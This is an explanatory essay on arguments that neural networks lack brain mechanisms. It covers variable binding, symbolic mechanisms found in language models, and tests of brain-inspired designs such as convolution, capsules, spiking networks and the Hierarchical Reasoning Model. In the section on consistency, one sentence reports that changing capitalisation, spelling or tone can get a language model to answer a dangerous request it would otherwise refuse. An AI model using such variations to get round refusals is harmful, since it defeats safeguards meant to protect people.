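The argument that artificial networks cannot do X because they lack M, the mechanism the brain uses to do it, requires the premise that M is the only way to do X. Without that premise, the same reasoning would imply that a pocket calculator cannot multiply because it has no neurons.

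The premise that X requires M is sometimes true. For example, a single logistic unit provably cannot respond only to signals of middling strength. Nobody has a comparable proof for reasoning or planning. People usually support the premise in those cases by noting that brains were long the only systems known to reason or plan. This shows that M is one way to do X, but not that it is the only way.

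The numbered premises can also be false. The brain may not do X by M, or a network may have learned M even though nobody built it in. "Cannot do X" is also ambiguous. It could mean that no network could ever do X, that ordinary training doesn't produce the ability, or only that networks are less reliable than people. The longest-running dispute of this kind is about variables, where M is a system of symbols.

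### Variables and binding

A variable is a placeholder that can take different values, such as *x* in f(*x*) = 2*x* or the subject of a sentence. Binding a value to a variable means recording it as the variable's current value, as in *x* = 7 or subject = dogs. An operation over variables works the same way whatever their values are, so someone who knows how to double a number can double one they have never seen before.

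Binding is difficult for a network because a pattern of activity can show which items are present without showing how they are arranged. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, and brains have to solve it too. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate it with "cats chase dogs". If a network represents a sentence by adding up patterns for its words, with (2, 1) for dogs and (1, 3) for cats, the total without the verb is (3, 4) whichever animal does the chasing.

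### The case for symbols

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known argument of this kind in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They started from systematicity, the fact that people who have certain abilities also have closely related ones. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats", for example, can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system has this property because it builds both sentences from the same parts with the same rule. A network of the kind then in use might learn one sentence without the other, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that such networks were not viable models of the mind.

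Their conclusion was about how to explain human thought, not about the limits of machines. They allowed that a network could implement a symbolic system, but thought the explanation would then lie in the symbols. The argument also depends on the difference between permitting systematicity and guaranteeing it. A network that could fail to be systematic might still become systematic with suitable training.

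According to Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, critics of Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that specialised networks can be more systematic, and people less systematic, than the two had claimed. Some newer network designs still failed to generalise systematically after training on perfectly systematic data, so new designs alone did not settle the dispute.

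The psychologist Gary Marcus gave the argument a more testable form in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). In a later talk, *The atoms of neural computation*, he lists what he thinks a system needs: variables, instances (the values), bindings between them, and operations. His standard example is a network that learns to copy four-digit binary numbers. Its training data contains only even numbers, such as 0110 and 1100, which all end in 0. When it receives 1111, it produces 1110.

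The network fails because of how it is trained. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the value of the input feeding it. The last input is 0 in every training example, so the weights leading out of it never change. The last output unit learns to produce 0, because that is always the right answer in training. Adding a layer of units between the inputs and outputs did not help. Marcus extends the point to reversing a string, doubling a number and any other rule that should hold for every possible value.

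The rule "copy three digits, then write 0" fits the training examples as well as "copy everything" does, so in a sense the network made no mistake, though people prefer the second rule. The failure also depends on giving each digit its own weights. If the same weights handled every digit, the network could learn to copy from the first three and apply what it had learned to the fourth. Marcus agrees that someone could design a network to operate over variables. He claims only that a network needs something equivalent to the items on his list to generalise in this way.

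Marcus also has evidence from a 1999 experiment, in which his group played seven-month-old infants sequences of syllables such as "la ta ta" and "ga na na". The infants then reacted differently to "wo fe fe" and "wo fe wo", though all these syllables were new to them. Marcus took this as a sign that they had learned a rule over variables. Critics answered that an infant's hearing might detect whether a syllable repeats the one before it, in which case ordinary statistical learning could learn the pattern. The experiment shows that infants can generalise a pattern to new sounds, but it doesn't show what mechanism they use.

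### Why a concept cell is not a variable

The Halle Berry neuron is somewhat like a word because it responds to her in whatever form she appears. Roy, who defends local codes, therefore treats such cells as evidence that the brain uses symbols.

Even if he is right, a symbol is not the same as a variable, and Marcus lists the two separately among the things the brain must represent. A concept cell is at most the value of a variable. "Aniston thanked Kudrow" and "Kudrow thanked Aniston" might activate the same two groups of cells, and nothing in that activity would show who thanked whom. To represent a variable, the brain would need activity that stands for whoever is doing the thanking, and a temporary link between that activity and the cells for Aniston. Rey and colleagues found that concept cells responded in much the same way whichever story a person appeared in. A value should behave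 this way, but the finding doesn't show how the brain records the person's role in the story.

Brain scans provide more relevant evidence. Marcus cites an experiment by Frankland and Greene in which people read sentences built from four nouns and five verbs, such as "the dog chased the man". A program learned to identify the doer and the recipient of the action from activity in part of the left temporal lobe. It learned from sentences with four of the verbs and also worked on sentences with the fifth. One area carried more information about the doer and a neighbouring one about the recipient, whichever noun filled the role. These areas behave more like variables than any concept cell does. But the program's success shows only that the areas contain this information, not how the brain uses it, and the experiment tested only four familiar nouns, whereas a variable can take any possible value.

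### How a distributed code can hold variables

In *Tensor product variable binding and the representation of symbolic structures in connectionist systems* (1990), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described a way for a distributed code to bind values to variables. He called the variables roles and the values fillers. Each role and each filler has its own list of numbers. To bind a filler to a role, the system multiplies every number in the filler's list by every number in the role's list, an operation called the tensor product. It then adds together the tensor products of all the role-filler pairs.

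Suppose the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1), while dogs are still (2, 1) and cats are still (1, 3). Four units can then hold both roles at once.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs as subject | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cats as object | 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Sum: dogs chase cats | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Sum: cats chase dogs | 3 | −1 | 4 | 2 |

The two sentences now have different patterns. Recovering a filler, called unbinding, takes only weighted sums:

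subject = ((unit 1 + unit 2)/2, (unit 3 + unit 4)/2)

object = ((unit 1 − unit 2)/2, (unit 3 − unit 4)/2)

For "dogs chase cats", the subject is ((3 + 1)/2, (4 − 2)/2) = (2, 1), which is dogs, and the object is ((3 − 1)/2, (4 + 2)/2) = (1, 3), which is cats. The same calculation works for a word the system has never had in a given role. A new word with the numbers (5, −2) becomes (5, 5, −2, −2) as a subject, and unbinding returns (5, −2). No unit is reserved for dogs or for subjects, because all four units take part in every binding.

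Unbinding recovers each filler exactly if no role is a weighted sum of the others. The method can need many units (10,000 for fillers of 1,000 numbers and roles of ten), but it refutes the claim that a distributed code cannot hold variables. It doesn't show that training ever produces such a code, because it was a proposal for how to design a network.

### How language models bind words

Language models constantly have to bind words. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies passages stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand. It can't have stored this connection in its weights, because the pairing is new in each passage.

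They proposed that the model adds a marker, which they call a binding ID, to the activity for a person and for that person's country. Alice and France would share one marker, and Bob and Thailand another. To test this, they estimated the difference between the two markers by averaging over many passages, then added or subtracted it to swap the markers without changing the words.

| Intervention in a 30-billion-weight LLaMA model | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
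|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' markers | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's markers | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |

"Correct" here means correct according to the original passage. Swapping one set of markers made the model pair each person with the other's country, and swapping both sets restored the original pairs. Random changes had almost no effect. These results would be unexpected if the model stored each pair as a unit. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model in two families, but one model used a different method on a question-answering task.

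Retrieval is messier in passages with more pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten binding tasks and found that they retrieve a word partly by the position of its pair in the text. This works well for pairs near the beginning or end but becomes unreliable in the middle. The models supplement it with two other methods, which use the word's partner and a direct pointer to the word itself. This combination is less uniform than the way a programming language stores variables.

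McCoy and colleagues tested for tensor products directly. They replaced a network's internal activity with its best tensor-product approximation and checked whether the network still gave the right answer. Ten networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters were still right at least 99.98% of the time when the roles recorded each letter's distance from both ends of the list. An approximation that gave every letter the same role failed, so the method can't fit just any code.

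McCoy and colleagues extended the test to seven language models, and to four kinds of task in one of them, GPT-OSS-20b. They also edited the activity itself. When they moved "clever" from one role to another in the activity for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the lawyer were clever. The approximation describes the form of the activity, and they do not claim that the network computes tensor products to produce it. They also had to supply the roles in advance, and a richer set of roles than the network uses would fit equally well.

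### Abstract rules in a language model

Binding a name to a country does not require a general rule. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave the model Llama3-70B a task much like the one for infants. Each problem had two complete examples of a pattern and an unfinished third. After "lamp river lamp" and "coin tree coin", for instance, "salt door" should continue with "salt". Some problems used this ABA pattern and others used ABB. The researchers chose the words at random, so associations between particular words could not help. The model was right 95% of the time.

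They traced the answer to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another.

1. In the early layers, one group compares the third word of each example with the first two. Its output mostly reflects whether the word plays the part of A or B, and depends much less on which word it is.
2. In the middle layers, a second group uses the finished examples to predict which variable comes next, here A.
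3. In the later layers, a third group finds the word currently bound to that variable, here "salt".

The evidence comes from interventions. "Lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp" end with the same word, but "lamp" stands for A in the first and B in the second. Copying the first group's output from one problem to the other pushed the model towards the answer for the other rule. Removing the most important heads from any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers instead removed the least important heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same effect.

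The heads are therefore necessary for this model to do this task, though another system might do it differently. The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the output of the first two groups still contains some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may explain a weakness in models, whose reasoning sometimes depends on what a problem is about and not only on its logical form. People's reasoning has the same weakness.

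### When training produces variables

Llama3-70B learned from an enormous amount of text, so its success doesn't show which conditions produce such a mechanism. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained much smaller networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. To detect abstract variables, they swapped the network's average activity for A with its average activity for B. The flip rate is how often the swap changed the answer to the one the other rule would give.

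| Feature of the training data | Setting | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct examples | 200 | near 0% |
| | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Vocabulary, with two rules | 50 words | 0% |
| | 100 words | 5% |
| | 500 words or more | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% |
| | 10 | 95% |
| Share of words that always play the same part | none | 98% |
| | all | near 0% |

The networks with a vocabulary of 100 words and two rules solved new problems of the same kind with almost no sign of abstract variables, so abstract variables were not necessary for the ability in that sense. But when Li and Webb trained networks with each word always playing the same part and then reversed the parts, networks with this small vocabulary failed, while those with a large vocabulary passed. This matters for the negative argument because whether a mechanism is necessary for an ability can depend on how hard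 the test of that ability is.

The reversed test resembles Marcus's copying problem, since each word appears in a role it never had in training. But the large-vocabulary networks had an advantage over his because they used the same numbers for a word wherever it appeared, so they could learn about it from other positions. In Marcus's network, the last digit had its own input unit, which was never active in training.

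Li and Webb also removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. A plain layered network without attention reached 100%. These results count against the view that variables require a special design, at least for this task. Some small-vocabulary networks developed abstract variables only with further training, long after they had learned to give the right answers, so anyone testing them early would have underestimated what the design could learn.

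These were small networks on artificial tasks. They developed the first of the three groups of attention heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama, but they applied the rule by a different method from the one the other two groups use. Nobody yet knows how the network without attention represents its variables.

### What remains of the objections

In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun argue that networks can learn to manipulate symbols. They describe Marcus as thinking that a system without this ability at the start will never have it. Marcus replies in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that he never ruled out learning the ability. He distinguishes systems that have symbol manipulation built in, systems that can acquire it with suitable training, and systems that can't acquire it. He placed the deep learning systems of the time in the last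 group, with some caveats.

The later experiments show that at least some networks can acquire it for some tasks. Marcus could accept this without giving up his belief in symbols, because he holds that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". But the second premise of the negative argument is then false, since these networks have the mechanism they were supposed to lack. When a language model writes and runs a program to do a calculation, the combined system is also a hybrid on Marcus's definition, so its success doesn't count against him. Anyone who tests his view therefore has to say beforehand whether the model may use such tools.

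His other objection is that networks are unreliable when a problem differs from what they saw in training. His example was Minerva, a language model that had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers. That example is out of date, as later models can do much harder mathematics. In their 2026 tests, McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20b, a fairly small model, was right more than 96% of the time on short arithmetic problems, on predicting the output of computer code and on two ways of rewriting sentences. It was right 94% of the time when turning active sentences into passive ones, but only 76% of the time on syllogisms, such as working out what follows from "all gamblers are painters" and "no polite agents are painters". A model that gets most syllogisms right has some of the ability, but it applies the rules less consistently than a symbolic program would.

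The current objection is therefore about consistency. Griffiths and colleagues report that changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead a language model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. Image generators have had trouble with binding, which means attaching each property to the right object. Browning and LeCun mention that a request for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel sometimes produced a pink beagle, or a squirrel in the harness. Griffiths and colleagues still found such errors in 2025, although people and models did about equally well at judging whether a picture matched a description of this kind. Human reasoning also departs from strict rules, so the fair comparison is with people taking the same test, not with a perfect symbolic system.

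Griffiths and colleagues also point out that language models learn from text and code that symbolic systems such as grammars and programming languages helped to produce. The models' success therefore doesn't show that intelligence is possible without symbols. It may show that a network can approximate a symbolic system after training on enough of its output. Marcus's case for building in some symbolic machinery could still hold as a claim about efficiency, since people learn language from far fewer words than these models do.

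### Backpropagation and the brain

The same form of argument appears in disputes about learning. Veres, for example, cited backpropagation as a major difference between networks and the brain. The claim is that networks cannot match human thought because they learn by a method the brain doesn't use.

In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), Francis Crick doubted that the brain uses backpropagation. If the brain used it literally, error signals would have to travel quickly backwards along axons, from a neuron's synapses to its cell body, and he knew of no evidence that they do.

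A separate set of backward connections could carry the signals instead, but the brain would then need some way to keep their weights matched to the forward weights. Suppose a unit sends its output to two others through weights of 0.5 and −1.0, and the error signals at those units are 0.2 and 0.4. Backpropagation uses the forward weights to give the first unit an error signal of (0.5 × 0.2) + (−1.0 × 0.4) = −0.3, before multiplying by the slope of the unit's own nonlinear function. If the backward connections had different weights, say 0.7 and −0.2, the signal would be 0.14 − 0.08 = 0.06, and the unit's incoming weights would change in the wrong direction.

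Later work made both difficulties look less serious. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn even if its backward weights are random and fixed, because the forward weights gradually come into rough agreement with them. *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), by Lillicrap and others, suggests that the brain might not send separate error signals. Feedback from later stages could instead shift a neuron's activity slightly towards a better value, and the neuron's synapses could adjust according to the difference between its activity with and without the feedback. Pyramidal cells, which receive feedback on separate dendrites, might be suited to this.

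Nobody has yet shown that the brain learns this way. Bartunov and colleagues reported in 2018 that some of the proposed methods did much worse than backpropagation on large image-recognition tasks. Crick's objection therefore holds against the idea that the brain uses literal backpropagation, but it doesn't rule out an approximate version.

Neither answer would determine what a trained network can do. Once training stops, the network's output depends on its design, its weights and its input, not on how it got those weights. The three-unit detector for middling signals works with weights that someone chose by hand, and it would work identically if backpropagation had found them. If two networks have the same design and weights, a difference in how they learned can't make one reason and the other merely imitate reasoning.

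The learning method can still affect which weights a network is likely to reach, how many examples it needs, and whether it can learn something new without losing what it learned before. An argument from backpropagation could therefore give a reason to expect a particular weakness, but finding out whether a network has that weakness requires testing it.

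## Choosing a network design because the brain has it

If the brain has a feature that networks lack, engineers may decide to build it in. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Demis Hassabis and three colleagues at DeepMind wrote that neuroscience could guide such decisions by suggesting new algorithms and validating existing ones. They held that finding a known algorithm in the brain is strong support for including it in a general intelligence.

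Engineers can take an idea from the brain without committing themselves to any claim, because they can test it on its merits like any other idea. Using the brain to validate a design is an argument from the brain to the network, and it requires the premise that whatever makes the feature useful to the brain also applies to the network. The difference matters most when a design performs badly. Hassabis and colleagues thought that if a disappointing method is central to how the brain works, further engineering effort is likely to succeed. Someone who used the brain only as a source of ideas would have no more reason to persist with that method than with any other.

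In *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, Čevora (2019) warns that people often mention a system's resemblance to the brain to suggest that it is more likely to succeed. One of his examples is the rectified linear function, which replaces negative values with zero and made networks easier to train. Its developers praised it as biologically plausible, but its output can grow without limit, while a neuron's firing rate has a maximum. Čevora attributes the function's success to its mathematical properties, which don't depend on how neurons behave.

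### A test for borrowed designs

The following steps test whether a brain feature is evidence for a design.

1. Name the function the feature serves in the brain, in terms that could apply to a machine. "The brain has fast and slow rhythms" doesn't name a function. "Slow activity keeps a plan stable while fast activity works out the details" does.
2. Ask whether the network faces the same constraint. Neurons have little energy to spend, fire at most a few hundred times a second and can't copy their synapses to another part of the cortex. A feature that exists because of these limits may be useless on a computer.
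3. Build a matched baseline. Train a second network without the feature, on the same data, with the same number of weights, the same computing time and equal effort spent on tuning.
4. Ablate the design. Borrowed features usually arrive with several other changes, so remove each component in turn and retrain, to find out which one produced the gain.
5. Repeat the comparison with larger networks and more data. Built-in structure can substitute for data, so its advantage may shrink as the data grows.

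### Convolution

Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at one angle and in one place, and others to an edge at that angle anywhere within a small region. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each cell of the second kind collects signals from several of the first kind. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into a network called the neocognitron, which alternates layers that detect patterns with layers that tolerate small shifts in position. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network with a related design to read handwritten postcodes.

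An edge or a loop means much the same wherever it appears in a picture, so a network can use the same weights to detect it in every position. Suppose 64 units receive an image of 16 by 16 pixels. If every unit connects to every pixel, the layer needs 256 × 64 = 16,384 weights. If each unit connects only to a window of 5 by 5 pixels, the layer needs 1,600. If all 64 units also share the same weights, it needs only 25. The small windows resemble the visual cortex, but the shared weights do not, because every neuron has its own synapses.

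LeCun compared these options in *Generalization and Network Design Strategies* (1989), using 320 handwritten digits for training and 160 for testing. A network with one fully connected intermediate layer got 87% right. One with two intermediate layers and small windows got 88.5%, a difference of two or three digits. Sharing weights in the first of those layers raised the score to 94%, and sharing them in both raised it to 98.4%. The largest gains came with weight sharing, which the cortex lacks, although the networks also differed in their numbers of units.

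Later researchers tested whether networks need convolution. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut pictures into square patches and gave them to a transformer, which can relate any patch to any other from the first layer. These vision transformers did worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, but better after training on about 300 million. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), by Smith and colleagues, trained convolutional networks on four billion images, with about as much computing power as vision transformers had used, and found the two designs about equally accurate. Convolution therefore reduces the amount of data a network needs, but a network with enough data can do without it.

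### Experience replay

A program that learns from rewards, such as the score in a video game, encounters many similar situations in a row. If it adjusts its weights after each one, it can fit the latest situation and get worse at earlier ones. With experience replay, the program stores its past moves and their results, and trains on random samples of them.

Long-Ji Lin introduced experience replay in 1992 to get more learning out of each experience. Two years later, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in the rat hippocampus that had fired together while the animal explored tended to fire together again while it slept. In 2015, a DeepMind team used replay to train a network on Atari games and described the mechanism as biologically inspired.

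*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih and colleagues, also reports how the system performed without replay. In the game Breakout, the full system scored about 317 points, and the version without replay scored about 10. Removing replay lowered the score in all five games the team tested, so replay clearly helped this system.

Replay is not the only way to give a network varied training data. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Mnih and colleagues ran many copies of the program at once, each at a different point in the game. This provided enough variety for the system to learn well without replay. A rat can't be in several places at once, so its hippocampus may be solving a problem that a computer can avoid. The hippocampus also often replays a route in order, forwards or backwards, whereas the Atari system replayed single moments chosen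 at random.

### Capsules and learning rules

Geoffrey Hinton compared capsules to minicolumns, small vertical groups of neurons in the cortex. A capsule is a group of units whose joint activity represents the pose (position, size and angle) of one part of an object. Each capsule predicts the pose of the whole object, and the network strengthens the connections between capsules whose predictions agree. Hinton hoped that capsules would correct a weakness of convolutional networks, which learn to recognise an object from a new angle mainly by seeing many examples.

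The first results looked promising. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), Sabour, Frosst and Hinton tested networks on handwritten digits distorted in ways that had not occurred in training. The capsule network got 79% right, compared with 66% for a convolutional network with a similar number of weights. But on small colour photographs, it did only about as well as early convolutional networks.

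Ablations then cast doubt on the mechanism. *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* (Paik and colleagues, 2019) reported that the procedures for strengthening connections often did worse than setting the strengths equally or at random. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter and colleagues, 2023) found that deeper capsule networks did not learn the intended hierarchy of parts and wholes, and that many of their capsules became inactive. The original advantage on distorted digits may be real, but it did not carry over to large image collections.

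Biologically motivated learning rules also looked better on small tasks than on large ones. In 2018, Bartunov and colleagues tested feedback alignment, which sends errors backwards through fixed random weights. It came close to backpropagation on handwritten digits. On ImageNet it misclassified about 93% of the photographs, compared with about 71% for backpropagation in a network of the same design. Each unit in that design took input from a small window, but units did not share weights, because the team wanted to avoid weight sharing as biologically implausible. A convolutional network, which does share weights, misclassified about 64% when trained by backpropagation.

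Akrout and colleagues (2019) later overcame much of this failure in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, where a network learned backward weights that matched its forward ones and performed nearly as well on ImageNet as one trained with backpropagation. This result is useful to neuroscientists because it makes this kind of learning more plausible in a brain. But a computer can read the forward weights directly, so engineers would need another reason to adopt the method, such as hardware on which moving weights around takes a lot of time or energy.

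### Spiking networks

An ordinary unit passes on a number every time the network runs. A spiking unit keeps a running total, called its potential, and sends a signal only when the total reaches a threshold. In a common version, the potential leaks a little at every time step:

new potential = (leak factor × old potential) + input

With a leak factor of 0.8, a constant input of 0.3 and a threshold of 1, the potential rises through 0.30, 0.54, 0.73 and 0.89 to 1.01 at the fifth step. The unit then spikes and resets. With an input of 0.1, the potential never rises above 0.5, so the unit never spikes.

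Spiking networks are attractive mainly because they can save energy. The next layer does no computation for a silent unit, and for a spike it only adds a weight instead of multiplying by it. Most graphics chips can't exploit this well, because they are built to process whole blocks of numbers, including zeros. Even on suitable hardware, the saving depends on how often units spike and how many steps the network runs. In *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks* (2024), Yan, Bai and Wong included the energy needed to move data in and out of memory, which many comparisons leave out. For one image network running for six steps, more than 93% of the units had to be silent before spiking saved energy on most kinds of hardware.

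Čevora wrote in 2019 that detailed neuron models and spiking networks had "failed profoundly to deliver any advantage to AI". More recent results are better, but they don't isolate the effect of spikes. Abreu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2, an Intel chip designed for sparse signals. In preliminary tests, it produced text up to three times as fast as transformers on a small graphics chip, using half the energy. Because the comparison changed both the model and the chip, it doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

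*SpikingBrain* (2025), by Pan and colleagues, describes language models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. The smaller one began responding to a text of four million word fragments more than 100 times faster than an ordinary transformer, mainly because it used a form of attention that requires less computation. The spiking scheme left about 69% of the signals at zero, but the team used graphics chips, so they couldn't measure how much energy those zeros would save on hardware built to take advantage of them.

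### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The clearest recent test of a brain-based design began in June 2025, when the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). The paper *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) called the brain a "compelling blueprint" for deep computation. It pointed out that higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower areas, that the brain has slow and fast rhythms, and that feedback loops let the brain refine its representations repeatedly.

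HRM has two modules, each a small transformer. The low-level module updates its state twice, using the input and the state of the high-level module. The high-level module then updates once, using the result. After two such cycles, the network produces an answer from the high-level state. An outer loop feeds both states back in, so the network can refine its answer up to 16 times. Wang and colleagues gave biological reasons for most of these choices, though they noted that the two modules do not correspond to particular brain rhythms.

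"Hierarchical Reasoning Model" reports HRM's results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a transformation, and the solver has two attempts to apply the same transformation to a new grid. HRM, with 27 million weights and about 1,000 training puzzles, scored 40.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger language model, scored 34.5%. A transformer of HRM's size, trained on the same puzzles, scored 21.0%.

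The comparison with o3-mini-high is weak evidence about the brain-based design, because the two systems also differed in almost every other way. The 21.0% baseline is more informative, but it lacked both the hierarchy and the mechanism for refining an answer, so either could have produced the gain.

Wang and colleagues also compared the trained model with the mouse cortex, using a measure of how many dimensions a system's activity occupies:

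participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

The ratio is the square of the summed variances along the activity's independent directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. If activity varies equally in three directions, the ratio is 3²/3 = 3. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, it is 100/66, or about 1.5. The ratio was 90 for HRM's high-level module, roughly three times the 30 for its low-level one. In the mouse, it was about 2.25 times as large in higher areas as in lower ones. In an untrained HRM, the two modules had nearly equal ratios.

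The untrained control shows that the difference comes from training, but not that it helps HRM solve puzzles. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence is correlational. A network could develop this pattern and do just as well without it.

### Taking the hierarchy apart

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, repeated the tests on puzzles it keeps hidden from developers. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which ARC Prize's researchers considered impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time.

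Researchers tested whether the hierarchy mattered by replacing the two modules of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) with an ordinary transformer that had about the same number of weights. They kept the rest of the training and testing procedure. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned it for the task. With only one pass through the outer loop, the two models did equally well. The remaining gap may not come from the hierarchy, because HRM used more computation.

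The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing a second pass raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight roughly doubled it. Most of this benefit arose during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer. The brain also refines its representations through feedback, so the results support this part of the biological rationale better. But ARC Prize notes that the loop resembles one in the Universal Transformer, an earlier design, and a programmer could think of checking and improving an answer without studying the cortex.

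In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) tested the hierarchy by removing it. An eight-layer model with only the low-level module performed about as well as HRM with four layers in each module. A model without a high-level module can't have HRM's difference in dimensions between modules, so that difference is probably not what makes HRM work.

HRM's small size also needs qualification. When it answers a puzzle, it receives the new grid and an identifying code, but not the puzzle's examples. It has to learn what the code means during training, so it can solve only puzzles whose examples it was trained on. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, counted about 449 million further weights in the table that stores these codes, which brings the official model's total to about 476 million. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on the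 examples from the 400 test puzzles, leaving out 560 other puzzles, HRM still scored 31%. Most of its performance therefore came from learning the test puzzles, and relatively little from skills learned from others.

### A smaller model without the biology

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, kept the idea of repeated refinement and dropped the biological argument. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces HRM's two modules with one two-layer network. It still has two states, but she explains them without reference to the brain. One holds the current answer and the other holds the reasoning behind it. The network updates the reasoning six times, then the answer once, and repeats. It needs both states because without the first it would have to store the answer with the reasoning, and without the second it would have no record of how it reached the answer.

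| Model | Weights in the network | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% | 55.0% |
| TRM | 7 million (5 million for Sudoku) | 44.6% | 7.8% | 87.4% |

The weight counts for HRM and TRM leave out the table of puzzle codes that both models use on ARC-AGI. This table is about the same size in each model. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the TRM paper won first place in the 2025 paper award.

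These totals show that a network can do better than HRM without separate modules, but not why, because TRM changed several things at once. Jolicoeur-Martineau therefore tested the changes separately on difficult Sudoku puzzles:

| Version of TRM | Sudoku puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Full design | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the two states | 82.4% |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
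| HRM's shortcut for backpropagation | 56.5% |

The last row concerns how errors travel back through the repeated updates. HRM sends them through only the final update of each module. Wang and colleagues preferred this shortcut because it saves memory and because they thought the brain was unlikely to trace errors back through a long history. The mathematics behind it assumes that the states have settled, so that further updates would not change them. Jolicoeur-Martineau argued that HRM makes too few updates for this to happen. Ren and Liu found that HRM can fail on a Sudoku with a single empty cell, and attributed this to the same false assumption (*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, 2026). Sending errors back through a full cycle of seven updates added 31 points to TRM's score, so a choice with a biological justification was also the one that lowered the score the most.

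Results on Sudoku don't always carry over to other tasks. Replacing the attention mechanism with a simpler layer raised TRM's Sudoku score from 74.7% to 87.4%, but the same change lowered its ARC-AGI-1 score from 44.6% to 29.6%. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared shared and separate modules with the same number of weights on several tasks. Shared modules did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separate ones did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting the Game of Life, and the two were nearly equal on arithmetic. The paper's own model, which has 13.6 million weights and shared modules, scored 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The paper attributes the model's success mainly to how it was trained and how its states were kept stable.

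### What survived of the brain-based idea

The tests count against separate modules, but fast and slow processing may still be useful. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, combined TRM's two states into one whose entries change at different speeds:

new state = (1 − *a*) × old state + *a* × network's output

The rate *a* ranges from 1 for the fastest entries to 1/49 for the slowest. After 30 updates, an entry with a rate of 1/7 retains about 1% of its original value, while the slowest entries retain about 54%. The model computes its answer only from the slower half, so a short-lived result in the fast entries can't change the answer directly.

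With every rate set to 1, this model solved 55.0% of the Sudoku puzzles. It solved 81.9% with every rate set to 1/7, and 91.2% with the full range of rates. The range of timescales added about nine points over the uniform rate of 1/7, without changing the number of weights or the amount of computation. This supports one part of HRM's original rationale better than any experiment in the HRM paper did. But Glass and colleagues explain the benefit differently. They think slow changes make it harder for the network to memorise its training puzzles, and memorisation is a problem for a model with only 1,000 of them. It is unknown whether the cortex has slow areas for the same reason.

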